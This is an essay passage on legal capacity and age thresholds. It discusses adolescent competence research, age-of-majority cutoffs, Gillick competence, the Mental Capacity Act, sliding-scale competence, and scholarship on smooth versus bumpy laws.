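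The researchers measured different things, so their findings don't contradict one another. This is also one reason the findings don't yield a single age of majority. Voting usually allows time to think, so Icenogle and colleagues' results support a lower age for voting than for full criminal responsibility. The age of majority covers both decisions made with time to think and decisions made under pressure. For example, a 17-year-old might read a loan agreement carefully at home but sign one without reading it in a showroom with her friends watching.

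The results are also averages. If 16-year-olds reach the adult average on some test, about half of them may still score below it, as may about half of adults. Average scores change gradually with age, so the age at which a group "reaches" the adult level depends partly on how small a difference a researcher is willing to ignore.

But even a perfect measurement would not show how much ability is enough. The studies compare adolescents with adults and don't measure them against what a decision requires. A 14-year-old may reason less well than most adults and still reason well enough to open a savings account. The Institute in Alberta declined to recommend an age of majority for a similar reason. It considered the question a matter of social policy, in which legal researchers had no special competence.

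### A line the Supreme Court knew was inexact

In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Constitution forbids executing anyone for a crime committed before the age of 18. The defendant, Christopher Simmons, was 17 when he committed a murder in Missouri.

Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, gave three reasons for treating juveniles as less culpable than adults: they are more impulsive, they give in more easily to pressure from others, and their characters are less settled. He acknowledged that these differences "do not disappear when an individual turns 18", and that some people under 18 are already more mature than some adults will ever be. But he reasoned that a line had to be drawn, and society already drew it at 18 for many purposes.

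Justice O'Connor, in dissent, would have let juries weigh each defendant's youth. Kennedy answered that a brutal crime might appal a jury so much that it gave too little weight to the defendant's immaturity. His defence of the age limit therefore requires only that the limit lead to fewer serious mistakes than juries would make, even if age is an imprecise guide to maturity.

Another dissenter, Justice Scalia, accused the American Psychological Association of inconsistency. It had told the Court in this case that people under 18 were too immature to be fully responsible, but had argued in an earlier case that adolescents could make decisions about abortion roughly as well as adults. Icenogle and colleagues' distinction largely resolves this inconsistency, because a girl deciding about an abortion usually has time to think and can consult a doctor. The distinction applies less well to Simmons,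 who had discussed his crime with friends beforehand. For a planned murder, the argument for reduced responsibility depends more on the majority's claim about unsettled character.

### An invented example

An example with invented numbers can show how an inexact age cutoff might still be the best one. Suppose there are 100 people at each age from 14 to 21, and the number competent to make a certain kind of decision is 20 at age 14, then 35, 50, 65, 80, 88, 93 and, at age 21, 96.

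An age limit wrongly excludes competent people below it and wrongly admits people above it who are not competent. A limit of 18 wrongly excludes 170 people (20 + 35 + 50 + 65) and wrongly admits 43 (20 + 12 + 7 + 4). A limit of 16 wrongly excludes only 55 but wrongly admits 128.

Suppose also that a wrong exclusion does 1 unit of harm and a wrong admission does 3. The total harm from each limit is then as follows.

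| Age limit | Competent at that age | Wrongly excluded | Wrongly admitted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 20 | 0 | 273 | 819 |
| 15 | 35 | 20 | 193 | 599 |
| 16 | 50 | 55 | 128 | 439 |
| 17 | 65 | 105 | 78 | 339 |
| 18 | 80 | 170 | 43 | 299 |
| 19 | 88 | 250 | 23 | 319 |
| 20 | 93 | 338 | 11 | 371 |
| 21 | 96 | 431 | 4 | 443 |

The best limit is 18, although it produces more errors than 16 or 17. Admitting an age group is worthwhile only if its competent members outnumber the others by more than three to one, so more than 75 in 100 must be competent. The 18-year-olds are the first group to pass, with 80 in 100.

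The best age limit depends on how much worse it is to admit someone who lacks capacity than to exclude someone who has it. If both errors were equally bad, 16 and 17 would tie for best, with 183 errors each. If a wrong admission were five times as bad, the best limit would be 19. Two legislators could therefore agree on every fact about adolescents and still vote for different ages. It would also make sense to set different ages for buying a gun and for choosing a library book, because a wrong admission does more harm in the first case.

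Now suppose officials could test everyone individually, and the test misjudged about 10% of competent people and 10% of incompetent people. Of the 800 people, 527 are competent and 273 are not, so the test would wrongly exclude about 53 and wrongly admit about 27. That is 80 errors, compared with 213 under the age limit. The total harm from errors would fall from 299 to about 135.

But the test requires 800 assessments. Since it saves about 164 units, it is worth using only if the burden of each assessment in money, time and humiliation is less than 164 ÷ 800, or about 0.21 of a wrong exclusion. Otherwise, the cruder rule is better. This calculation also assumes that the examiners are honest, and the history of such tests gives reason to doubt that.

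Most of the benefit of testing comes near the age limit of 18. Among the 17-year-olds, the limit wrongly excludes 65 people, which counts as 65 units of harm, while the test's errors would count as only 17. Among the 14-year-olds, the limit does 20 units of harm and the test would do 26, because it would wrongly admit 8 of the 80 who are not competent. Testing 14-year-olds would therefore do more harm than good even if the test were free.

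### Four conditions for using age

The example works because its numbers make age a good proxy. Age limits are reasonable when four conditions hold:

1. Age tracks the relevant capacity.
2. Age is cheap to verify.
3. Everyone crosses the line, so exclusion is temporary.
4. Adults' abilities are close enough for one line to serve them all.

If age did not track capacity, an age limit would sort people no better than a lottery. Suppose that 60 people in every group were competent. With the same weights for each kind of error, the weighted errors would total 720 under a limit of 18, but only 480 if everyone were excluded. The research on adolescents suggests that age tracks the relevant abilities fairly well up to the late teens and much less well after that, so nobody could defend a limit of 40 for signing contracts by claiming that people become competent at that age.

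An age limit loses part of its advantage over a direct test of capacity when age is hard to verify. According to Bracton, a thirteenth-century treatise on English law, when judges could not tell by looking at someone whether he was of age, at least twelve men, some of them his relatives, had to swear whether he had reached 21. Birth certificates later made this unnecessary, but the problem has returned online. About half of the Australian children who kept their accounts said that the platform had never asked them to verify their age. Critics of stricter checks warn that many more people, including adults, would have to hand over sensitive identity documents.

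A person's legal age must also be hard to change. In *Legal Age*, Boni-Saenz (2022) discusses Emile Ratelband, a 69-year-old Dutchman who asked a court to make him legally 49 because he felt younger and was very fit. The court refused. Boni-Saenz compares definitions of age partly by how accurate they are and how easily officials can apply them. He writes about adults, but both standards also apply to minors. If people could choose their legal age by how mature they felt, the 14-year-olds who qualified as adults would mainly be the most confident ones.

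The third condition most clearly separates age from sex or race. Even if one sex did slightly better on average at some task, a rule excluding the other would apply for a person's whole life. The competent 14-year-old in the example has to wait four years, after which the rule never applies to her again. The adults who impose this wait have been through it themselves, so they know roughly what they are asking of her and are less likely to ask too much.

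The fourth condition requires nearly all adults to be good enough at what the law lets them do, but not equally able. At 21, 96 of the 100 people in the example are competent, so a further line at 30 would achieve very little. Some tenants understand their leases much better than others, but almost all of them know that they have to pay the rent. Adults with severe dementia are an exception. They passed the age of majority long ago, so an age limit cannot identify them and the law needs other rules for them.

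### The objection from capable minors

Even when all four conditions hold, the rule excludes the 170 competent people below the line. One of them might reasonably complain that officials are judging her by what other people her age are like. If she can make the decision as well as an adult can, the usual reason for overruling her does not apply to her, even though the rule produces good results on the whole.

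The best reply is to compare whole lives. At any moment an age limit treats a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old differently, but over a lifetime it treats them alike, since each is a minor for 18 years and an adult from then on. The rule does not put anyone in a permanently lower class or imply that anyone is inferior to other people of the same age.

This reply doesn't show that the burden is equal. Suppose Ana becomes competent at 14 and Ben at 19. Both come of age at 18, so Ana loses four years in which she could have decided well for herself, while Ben gets a year of freedom he isn't ready for. Some people also die before they turn 18 and never get the legal powers of an adult.

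The reply also gives no basis for choosing a particular age, since a country that treated everyone as a minor until 40 would be just as equal over a lifetime. It is therefore only as good as the other reasons for the limit. It is reasonable to ask Ana to wait too if the wait is fairly short and most of those waiting do need protection.

The argument that age limits treat people equally over a lifetime is most convincing when what a young person loses can be made up later. Someone who cannot rent a flat at 17 can rent one at 18. The argument is much weaker when a decision is irreversible, such as whether to have an operation, or when a referendum will settle a question for decades, because the person has only one chance to decide. This is a good reason to set a lower age for medical consent, as the UK Parliament did in 1969.

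## Staged ages and individual tests of competence

A lower age for medical consent gives a capable minor like Ana one adult power early. Legislators and judges can also make the change at 18 less abrupt by granting adult powers at different ages, making exceptions for particular minors, or testing the competence of individuals, including adults.

### Ages in stages

The German Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*), in the University of Texas's translation, divides childhood into two stages for contracts. A child under seven cannot make a valid contract. From seven until 18, she has limited power to contract and needs her parents' consent unless the transaction brings her only a legal advantage.

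An eight-year-old can therefore accept a bicycle as a gift, but she cannot buy it on her own, even for a tenth of its value, because she would take on a duty to pay. If she buys it anyway, the contract takes effect only if her parents approve it. If the seller asks them to decide and they don't answer within two weeks, the contract lapses. But under section 110 the purchase is valid from the start if she pays in full with money her parents gave her for that purpose or to spend as she liked. Parents can therefore widen a child's powers gradually by giving her more pocket money, without an official having to assess her.

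The line at seven is still abrupt. A six-year-old who buys an ice cream has made no valid contract, though a lawsuit over it is unlikely. But when an adult who permanently lacks the power to contract makes a cheap everyday purchase, section 105a, which Smits reprints in *Contract Law*, treats the contract as valid once both sides have done their part.

English law has no general scheme of this kind, but sets different ages for different matters.

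| Matter | Age in England |
|---|---|
| Criminal responsibility | 10 |
| Light part-time work | 14, or 13 where local by-laws allow it |
| Full-time work | About 16, when compulsory schooling ends |
| Consent to medical treatment | 16 |
| Most binding contracts | 18 |

The work and contract ages fit together because an employment contract binds a minor if it benefits her on the whole. The age of criminal responsibility is harder to defend. A ten-year-old may well know that burglary is wrong long before she can understand a loan, but blame also depends on self-control, which develops late. Until 1998, prosecutors had to prove that a child aged 10 to 13 knew her act was seriously wrong and not just naughty. Parliament then abolished this requirement, so criminal responsibility now begins at ten without an individual test of what the child understood.

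Staged ages let legislators weigh the errors separately for each power. They don't help an unusually mature 12-year-old, because she still has to wait until she reaches the age set for each power.

### Exceptions for individual minors

In 1980 the British government advised doctors that, in unusual cases, they could prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters, asked the courts to declare the advice unlawful. The House of Lords ruled against her by three votes to two in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority and another* (1985).

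According to the Global Health and Human Rights Database, Lord Scarman rejected earlier cases that relied on a fixed age and wanted a test that reflected how gradually children grow up. Under his test, the parents' right to decide about treatment ends when the child has "sufficient understanding and intelligence" to understand fully what the doctor proposes. The MDU's *Gillick competence* explains that a doctor has to judge this for each child and each decision. A 13-year-old might be able to consent to stitches but not to heart surgery. According to ABDO's *Gillick Competence*, the law presumes that people over 16 can consent, but a younger child has to show the necessary understanding.

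Lord Scarman set a high standard for girls seeking contraception. He expected a girl to understand the moral and family questions involved, including the emotional effects of pregnancy and abortion. Many adults would find that difficult, but they do not have to demonstrate this understanding to get a prescription.

*Gillick* was about consent, and later courts gave less weight to a minor's refusal. In *Re W* (1992), the Court of Appeal authorised treatment for a 16-year-old girl with anorexia who had refused to move to a specialist unit. The judges did not need to find her incompetent, because they reasoned that a doctor needs only one valid consent and that a court could give it if the girl would not. A competent minor in England can therefore consent to treatment on her own authority, but a court can override her refusal.

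Some American states have a similar exception, the mature minor doctrine. The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted it in *Cardwell v. Bechtol* (1987), after an osteopath treated a 17-year-old without her parents' consent. The court combined the doctrine with the old "rule of sevens", under which children under seven lack the capacity to consent. Courts presume that children from seven to 14 also lack it and that those from 14 have it, but evidence about the particular child can overturn either presumption. From seven onwards, age therefore determines who has the burden of proof, but not the outcome.

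The Illinois Supreme Court held in *In re E.G.* (1989) that the mature minor doctrine may give a minor the right to refuse life-saving treatment. The case concerned a 17-year-old Jehovah's Witness with leukaemia. A judge must find clear and convincing evidence of the minor's maturity and weigh the minor's wishes against other interests, including those of the parents.

Emancipation covers much more than medical decisions. In California, a minor can ask a court to emancipate her if she is at least 14, lives apart from her parents with their consent or acquiescence, manages her own money and has a lawful income. The judge must also find that emancipation would not be against her interests. She can then sign contracts and sue as an adult can, though she still cannot vote or buy alcohol.

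These conditions mostly concern how a minor lives, not how well she reasons. Supporting oneself at 15 is better evidence of competence than reaching a set age, but it is still a proxy, because an equally capable 15-year-old who lives happily with her parents does not qualify.

### One decision at one time

Older laws often dealt with adults who could not manage their affairs by removing most of their powers at once. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales to people aged 16 and over, takes a narrower approach. (The Act's word "capacity" roughly means competence.) Everyone starts with a presumption of capacity, and anyone who disputes it has to show that the person more probably than not lacks it. A person is unable to make a decision if she cannot do any one of the following:

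- understand the relevant information
- retain it
- use or weigh it in deciding
- communicate the decision by any means

A person need only remember the information long enough to decide. Others must take all practicable steps to help them, for example by using simple language or pictures, before treating them as unable to decide. An unwise choice is not enough to prove incapacity. The inability must also result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain.

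A finding that someone lacks capacity applies only to a particular decision at a particular time. *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide from the mental health charity Mind, gives moving into a care home as an example of a more complicated decision that someone may be unable to make. The same person may still be able to choose her clothes or lunch. A man who is delirious with an infection on Monday may be able to decide on Thursday, so doctors should wait if they safely can. If he can't decide and the matter is urgent, others have to act in his best interests.

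Pugh (2024), in *Capacity, Autonomy, and Risk*, calls decision-making capacity a range property, like Rawls's moral personality. The Act therefore still sets thresholds, but it sets them separately for each decision. An adult with dementia may meet the threshold for one decision and not for another, and nobody has to combine the results into an overall judgment about her.

### The sliding scale

The level of ability required for competence may depend on the stakes of the decision. In *Competence and incompetence*, the first chapter of their book *Deciding for Others*, Buchanan and Brock (1990) argue that the standard should serve both the patient's well-being and her self-determination, and they deny that finding someone competent is simply a factual measurement. A patient needs only a low level of ability if her choice looks much better for her than the alternatives, but a high level if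 it looks much worse.

Pugh's example is Joe, who has cancer that surgeons can remove safely and easily. Suppose Joe's ability to understand and weigh the facts is 6 out of 10, and the sliding scale requires 3 to accept the operation and 8 to refuse it. Joe is then competent to accept the operation but not to refuse it. Buchanan and Brock knowingly accept this result.

It seems odd to call a patient competent to accept surgery but not to refuse it, because both choices require the same information. He can't sensibly accept without knowing what will happen if he refuses. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, argue that competence belongs to the person, so it should not change with his answer. They imagine a patient with puzzling symptoms who declines more tests because he is in no pain and would rather wait. One doctor thinks waiting is fairly safe and another thinks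 it is dangerous. On a sliding scale that requires more competence for riskier choices, the first may call him competent and the second incompetent, although they agree completely about his mental abilities.

Culver and Gert would let doctors openly overrule some competent patients. In one of their cases, a severely depressed man understands that electroconvulsive therapy would probably help him, but refuses it, along with food and fluids, because he wants to die. They think his doctors may treat him because his refusal is seriously irrational, since he will die and neither he nor anyone else will gain by it. In their view, calling him incompetent only hides the real reason for treating him.

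Buchanan and Brock reply that this power would invite abuse, since doctors tend to find unusual values irrational. The worry is reasonable, but it also applies to their own scale. A doctor who cannot openly overrule an unusual choice can rate it as risky and then demand more ability from the patient, so patients who disagree with their doctors face the highest standard.

However, Culver and Gert go too far when they claim that a patient in Joe's position could never count as competent on the sliding scale, because he would count as incompetent whenever he refused. If Joe's ability were 9, he would meet the standard for refusing.

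Two court cases involving patients with gangrene show how a court can allow for this. In 1978 a Tennessee court authorised surgeons to amputate Mary Northern's feet against her wishes. According to Stanford University's *Capacity and the competent patient*, the operation never took place and she died in hospital. Northern had insisted that her feet were only dirty, and the court indicated that it would have accepted a refusal from someone who understood her condition. In the English case *Re C* (1994), a man with paranoid schizophrenia refused to have his leg amputated below the knee, although a surgeon put his chance of surviving without the operation at about 15%. The judge found that he understood and believed what the doctors had told him, and upheld his refusal. He survived. Both patients faced a grave risk, but only one understood it, so the different rulings can be explained without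 a higher standard for refusals.

### Where the difference between yes and no comes from

Defenders of the sliding scale can say that a person's ability stays the same and only the required level changes. Wilks, an early defender, compares a mediocre acrobat who is competent to walk a tightrope with a safety net below but not without one. Pugh answers that walking a tightrope well includes not getting hurt, whereas people can make a decision that is fully their own and still suffer for it, as smokers do.

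A more promising defence is that mistakes about competence tend to do more harm when a patient refuses treatment. Doctors usually recommend treatments that are good for the patient, so if they wrongly think Joe competent when he accepts, he still gets a useful operation, but if they make the same mistake when he refuses, he may die. Douglas (2022), in *A Pragmatic Argument for an Acceptance-Refusal Asymmetry in Competence Requirements*, therefore supports a stricter test for refusals. The psychiatrist Alec Buchanan (2004), in *Mental capacity, legal competence and consent to treatment*, similarly suggests that higher stakes call for a wider margin for error. On this view, Joe needs the same ability either way, but he has to show more of it when he refuses.

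Pugh objects that Douglas counts only one of the two mistakes. If Joe is competent and surgeons operate on him by force, they seriously wrong him too, and a stricter test makes that more likely. Pugh would keep the same threshold whether Joe agrees or refuses, and ask for better evidence when more is at stake. If Joe agrees, a short conversation may be enough. If he refuses, his doctors might consult a specialist and ask his family whether the refusal fits his long-held values. A more thorough assessment can correct mistakes in both directions, but it takes time and may distress him, so it isn't worth doing for every decision.

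This is the most convincing of the proposals, but some patients will still be borderline after the best possible assessment, and doctors then have to choose which mistake to risk. Doctors who presume capacity will resolve the doubt in Joe's favour, while those who use a sliding scale will resolve it against him.

*Re W* can be explained without any of this. The minor's consent and refusal had different effects because someone else could also authorise her treatment. An adult's refusal has more force than a minor's partly because nobody else can usually consent for a competent adult who refuses.

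### Examiners who abuse the test or disagree

Individual tests of competence depend on the people who give them to judge fairly. Mississippi's 1890 constitution required voters to be able to read a section of the state constitution, understand it when it was read aloud, or give a reasonable interpretation of it. Local officials judged the answers, and several Southern states used tests like this to keep Black citizens from voting.

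The US Supreme Court described the results of voter literacy tests in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966). A Mississippi registrar had rejected six Black applicants with university degrees, three of whom also had master's degrees. In Louisiana a white applicant had passed by writing "FRDUM FOOF SPETGH". Congress suspended the tests in much of the South in 1965 and throughout the country in 1970, and made the ban permanent in 1975.

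This history is a stronger argument against testing voters than against testing patients. Registrars had a political interest in the outcome and could examine anyone who wanted to vote, and applicants had to prove their competence. Under the Mental Capacity Act, the burden of proof falls on whoever claims that a patient lacks capacity. But some of those who question a patient's capacity also have something to gain, such as a hospital that needs the bed or a son who wants to sell the house. An age limit is much harder for them to manipulate, because it depends only on a person's date of birth.

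Honest examiners also disagree. In *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimer's Disease* (1997), Marson and colleagues had five doctors watch videotaped interviews and judge who could consent to treatment. The doctors agreed 98% of the time about healthy older people, but only 56% of the time about patients with mild Alzheimer's disease, whose capacity was really in doubt. Whether these patients were judged competent therefore depended heavily on the doctor.

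Better methods improve agreement between assessors. In *Reliability of Mental Capacity Assessments in Psychiatric In-patients* (2005), Cairns and colleagues had two interviewers separately assess 55 patients with the help of a structured interview. Their agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. However, two assessors can agree and both be wrong. Pugh notes that there is no gold standard for capacity assessments, so nobody can check them against a known right answer. The invented test in the age-limit example misjudged one person in ten, but a real test's error rate is very hard to establish.

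### Article 12 and supported decision-making

The United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in 2006. Under Article 12, people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all aspects of life, and states must give them access to the support they may need to exercise it. In *General Comment No. 1* (2014), the committee that monitors the treaty interpreted this article to mean that a lack of mental ability, real or perceived, never justifies taking away someone's legal capacity.

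The committee rejects even tests tied to a single decision. It argues that they are applied to people with disabilities in a discriminatory way, and that assessors assume they can accurately judge the workings of another person's mind, then deny a basic right to anyone who fails.

The charge of discrimination against the Mental Capacity Act has some merit. Suppose two men each fail to weigh the risks of a bad investment, one because he has a brain injury and the other because he is reckless. Under the Act, only the first can lose the right to make the decision. A legislator could address this by dropping the impairment requirement, but then many more people would be open to assessment.

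The committee wants supported decision-making to replace substitutes who decide for people. If a woman with a learning disability inherits money, a supporter she trusts might explain the options in plain language, go to the bank with her and help her tell the staff what she wants, but she makes the decision. In British Columbia, an adult can appoint someone to help her decide even if she couldn't make an ordinary contract. Relevant considerations include whether she can express approval and disapproval and whether she trusts the person she has chosen.

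Support can help someone pass a test of competence they would otherwise fail. The philosopher Daniel Wikler argued that competence depends partly on how difficult a society makes its tasks. A lease in plain language, for example, is easier to understand than one in legal jargon. There is therefore good reason to try support before concluding that anyone is incompetent, though it may not always be enough.

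Some people cannot form the decision that a supporter is supposed to help them carry out. A man in a coma has no present view about surgery. A woman with a profound intellectual disability may show clearly that she likes music and hates needles, but have no view about chemotherapy. For such cases the committee recommends following the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's best interests. That works fairly well for the man if he used to talk about what he would want. For the woman, the supporter has to weigh her dislike of needles against years of life she has never thought about, and so ends up making the decision for her.

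A person's will and preferences can also conflict, as when a patient with anorexia wants to live but refuses every meal. Whoever decides which wish is really hers is judging her state of mind, as an assessor of competence would.

In 2018, Peru ended guardianship on grounds of disability. People in a coma who have not already named a supporter still have restricted legal capacity, and judges can appoint supporters for people who cannot express their will. Such exceptions seem unavoidable, but they are much narrower than a rule that takes away all of someone's powers because of a diagnosis.

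The committee does not extend its argument to children. It notes that the Convention recognises their developing capacities and requires adults to give their views weight according to age and maturity. But if a forty-year-old woman who reasons like a ten-year-old keeps her legal capacity, denying it to a ten-year-old needs a justification. The best one available is that the child's restrictions end when she grows up, while the woman's might last for life.

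## Whether law should follow gradual differences

When the law sets different ages for different adult powers, children gain those powers one at a time, but they still gain each one all at once. A law could instead expand a child's powers a little every month.

The legal scholar Adam Kolber named the two kinds of law in a 2014 article, *Smooth and Bumpy Laws*. Under a smooth law, a gradual change in the facts gradually changes the outcome. Under a bumpy law, a small change in the facts can make no difference or an enormous one. *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (Kolber, 2016) compares a smooth law to a dimmer switch, which brightens a room gradually as someone turns it.

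### A slightly careless driver

Suppose a driver injures a pedestrian, causing £1 million in losses, and we can score the driver's carelessness from 0 to 100, with anything up to 50 counting as reasonable. The driver owes nothing at 50, but owes the full £1 million at any score from 51 to 100. *Line Drawing in the Dark* (Kolber, 2021) uses accident law as an example of bumpiness for this reason.

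A more gradual law can help one person near the line but hurt another. It might charge the driver £20,000 for every point above 50, so that she owed £20,000 at 51 and £1 million at 100. But if she was only slightly careless, at 51, the pedestrian would have to bear the other £980,000, although he did nothing wrong.

A gradual rule works better when both sides are at fault. Many American courts used to refuse compensation to anyone whose carelessness had contributed even slightly to an accident, so a cyclist who was 5% to blame for a £100,000 injury would have received nothing. Most jurisdictions now divide the loss according to fault, which would give her £95,000. Some keep a cutoff and allow her compensation only if the other party was more than half to blame.

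The age of majority is bumpy in both of the ways Kolber describes. A person's power to borrow money changes very little between the ages of 15 and 16, or between 40 and 41, but it changes almost completely on the day she turns 18.

Kolber's main argument for smooth laws is that they make mistakes less harmful. If the best age for borrowing is 17 and a half, an age limit of 18 bars everyone between those ages from borrowing. If the amount people could borrow rose gradually with age, setting the scale six months too late would only make their loans somewhat too small.

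Kolber doesn't think smooth laws are always better. In the United States, police officers can arrest someone in public without a warrant if they have good reason to believe that person has committed a felony. Some felonies are not very serious, but officers need a line they can apply on the street, and Kolber finds it hard to think of a better one.

### Drawing lines in the dark

Kolber imagines lining up a hundred women by height and asking people where the tall ones begin. One person might pick the tallest 10 and another the tallest 40. Neither is wrong, because nobody has told them whether "tall" means tall enough to reach a shelf or to play professional basketball.

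He thinks American jurors often face the same problem. When a reckless driver kills someone, they may have to decide whether the driver was reckless enough for murder or only for manslaughter. The judge tells them that murder requires "extreme indifference to the value of human life", but usually doesn't tell them what sentence each verdict carries. If they knew that manslaughter carried up to ten years and murder at least eleven, they could ask whether this driver deserved more than ten.

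Legislators can't set a well-informed age limit by asking a psychologist whether 17-year-olds are mature unless they tell her what the 17-year-olds will be allowed to do. Similarly, they need to say what depends on the answer before asking whether a great ape has the capacities of a person.

Knowing the consequences can also distort a judgment. A juror who thinks eleven years is too harsh may refuse to convict a driver who plainly meets the definition of murder, and a researcher who wants to experiment on apes has a motive to set the standard for personhood just above what apes can meet. Kolber replies to the first worry that jurors who have to guess only add noise. That reply is good where the legal definition gives little guidance, but weaker where the definition is clear and jurors dislike it.

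### The continuity argument

The general case for smooth laws is that they match morality. Segev, in *Continuity in Morality and Law* (2021), states it as follows:

1. Morality is usually continuous, meaning that a gradual change in one morally significant factor gradually changes another.
2. In most cases, the law ought to follow morality.
3. So in many cases the law ought to be continuous too.

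The conclusion is weaker than either premise because the exceptions to both apply to it. If morality is continuous in 80% of cases, and the law should follow it in 80% of those, the argument supports continuous law in 64% of cases.

Segev points out that most people do not believe that right and wrong are continuous. Suppose a donor can save either 100 lives or 99 at the same cost. According to the standard form of consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, she must save the 100, and saving 99 is wrong even though the results are only slightly worse. Many other moral theories have sharp lines too, such as a ban on harming people intentionally. If these theories are right, the slightly careless driver did something wrong and the barely careful one did not, so it may be fair to treat them very differently.

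Segev himself thinks that actions are only better or worse, with no important line between right and wrong. On this view, saving 99 lives is almost as good as saving 100. He therefore accepts that morality is continuous in this respect, but admits that he is relying on an unpopular theory.

A further difficulty for the argument is that a young person's right to decide for herself may not grow gradually, even though her understanding does. If she is entitled to make a decision as soon as she understands it well enough, morality itself contains a threshold, and giving her half the power to decide would be wrong both before and after she reaches it. A law that extended this power gradually would then be useful mainly because nobody knows exactly when she reaches the threshold.

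Segev also doubts that the law should usually track morality. Simple, clear laws and continuous laws, which follow every moral difference, can both prevent undeserved suffering, and which kind prevents more depends on facts that nobody has collected. He suspects that people favour continuous laws partly because people give too much weight to short-term effects. They readily feel sorry for a driver who was barely careless and lost her savings, but are less likely to notice everyone who drove more carefully because the rule was strict.

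He concludes that the evidence doesn't settle how continuous the law should be, and thinks it is as likely to be too continuous already as not continuous enough. This is a reasonable conclusion about the law as a whole, but legislators never have to decide about all of it at once. They can ask of a particular rule how often people fall near the line, how much a mistake would harm them, and whether officials could apply a graded rule honestly. Courts have long divided losses between careless parties, which is some evidence that officials could.

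### Can cases in between be ranked?

A law that follows gradual differences has to place each case on a scale. If a case is 60% of the way to being a contract, it seems fair to give it 60% of the treatment a contract gets. Katz and Sandroni (2021), in *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality*, object that this requires at least a rough ordering of the cases in between, which they argue is generally impossible.

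One difficulty is that some beings cannot be ranked against each other, as when one has the better memory and the other the better command of language. Katz and Sandroni borrow an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott. A thousand people scattered across Hyde Park are arguably a crowd, and so are six angry people shouting outside a government building. Adding a seventh person makes the angry group more of a crowd than it was, but not clearly more of a crowd than the thousand in the park.

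A sensible way of comparing cases can produce a circular ranking. Suppose a court wants to let three 16-year-olds borrow money in proportion to their maturity, and has given each of them marks out of ten.

| | Understanding | Self-control | Resisting pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Eli | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Femi | 3 | 8 | 5 |

The court counts one teenager as more mature than another if she does better on at least two of three measures: understanding, self-control and resistance to pressure. Dina is more mature than Eli because she has better understanding and self-control. Eli is more mature than Femi because he has better understanding and resists pressure better. But Femi is more mature than Dina because he has more self-control and resists pressure better. Whichever teenager the court allows to borrow the most, one of the others has a better claim.

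The same marks could describe three beings whose personhood people dispute, if the columns were relabelled as self-awareness, reasoning and self-government. Each being would be more of a person than one of the other two and less than the other. A law that protected them in proportion to their degree of personhood would have no consistent order to follow. Refusing to compare them would not help a hospital with only one bed, because it would still have to choose which of them to admit.

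Katz and Sandroni think such problems explain why courts prefer all-or-nothing decisions. They imagine a committee with about six jobs to fill and a hundred applicants. Its members all want to hire three, all reject ninety, and disagree about the other seven. They would struggle to justify hiring exactly six, because they have no agreed way to rank the seven. But they could justify hiring only the three everyone supports, or all ten who have any support. Similarly, legislators could grant full protection to beings that meet every criterion of personhood, or to beings that meet at least one. They would still have to choose between the two policies, and Katz and Sandroni admit that such a choice is rather ad hoc.

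The circle comes from counting how many measures each teenager wins, so it is less of a threat than it first appears. If the court adds up the marks instead, all three have 16 and can borrow the same amount. Adding up marks never produces a circle, but the order still depends on the weights, and the court can put any of the three first by choosing which column to double. Katz and Sandroni's argument therefore supports the claim that any ranking of such cases will be contestable, but not the stronger claim that no ranking is possible.

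Katz and Sandroni's most relevant example for personhood is the development of a fertilised egg into a newborn, which many people regard as a gradual increase in value. They say that two newborns are more valuable than one, but that two newly fertilised eggs are not more valuable than one, because if they never developed further there would only be more to throw away. On this argument, value can't rise steadily from the beginning. Someone who thinks that an embryo matters from conception will reject this, but even if it is right, the stages could still have an order. Value might stay at or slightly below zero for some weeks and then rise gradually, and a smooth law could follow it.

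Grading young people's powers by age avoids the ranking problem, because everyone can agree on who is older. A legislator who does this doesn't have to decide whether understanding matters more than self-control. The method involves some inaccuracy, since Dina, Eli and Femi would all get the same powers on the same day. But the ranking objection applies to grading people by maturity or personhood, and hardly at all to grading them by age.

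### When the line changes what people think

Many people feel that selling beer to someone aged 17 years and 11 months is much worse than selling it to him two months later. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), in *Law and Norms*, tested whether the law itself produces such opinions, which might otherwise seem to be evidence of a sharp moral line at 18. Their experiments involved about 7,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and China.

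Participants read short stories about someone whose behaviour was just inside or just outside a legal limit. In one story, a shopkeeper sells alcohol to a young man known as a local vandal. Each participant saw only one version of each story, so nobody could compare a customer just under 18 with one just over. Most participants could win money by correctly guessing how other people would rate the behaviour, which gave them a reason to report the general opinion rather than their own.

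An earlier version of the study, by Lane and colleagues (2021), gives detailed results for 1,248 people in the UK. Ratings ran from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). The last column shows how much the average rating fell from one side of the limit to the other, across several groups of participants.

| Law | Just legal | Just illegal | Fall in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of consent | 16 years 1 month | 15 years 11 months | 0.74 to 0.96 |
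| Selling alcohol | 18 years 1 month | 17 years 11 months | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| Undeclared cash at customs | €100 under the limit | €100 over the limit | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Drink driving (blood alcohol) | 0.079% | 0.081% | 0.38 to 0.61 |
| Speeding on a motorway | 69 mph | 71 mph | 0.27 to 0.78 |

For the two age limits, crossing the line lowered the rating by a third to just over half of the scale, while a difference of a month or two on the same side hardly changed it. The effect was weaker for driving limits, perhaps because participants thought that drivers often break them by accident and that the police have trouble measuring exactly.

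The researchers assume that opinion would change smoothly around these points without a law. They checked this partly by adding a made-up limit to each story, such as a campaign group's proposal for a drinking age of 18 and a half. In seven of ten tests, the made-up limit had no statistically significant effect. In one of the other three, about speeding, people rated behaviour beyond the made-up limit as slightly more appropriate. Drink driving was the only case where a made-up limit mattered about as much as the real one.

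These results weaken any argument that the age of majority must be in the right place because crossing it feels important. If Parliament had chosen 19, people would probably feel much the same about a customer aged 18 years and 11 months as they now do about one aged 17 years and 11 months. The results also complicate the continuity argument, because they suggest that the law produces some of the morality it is supposed to track.

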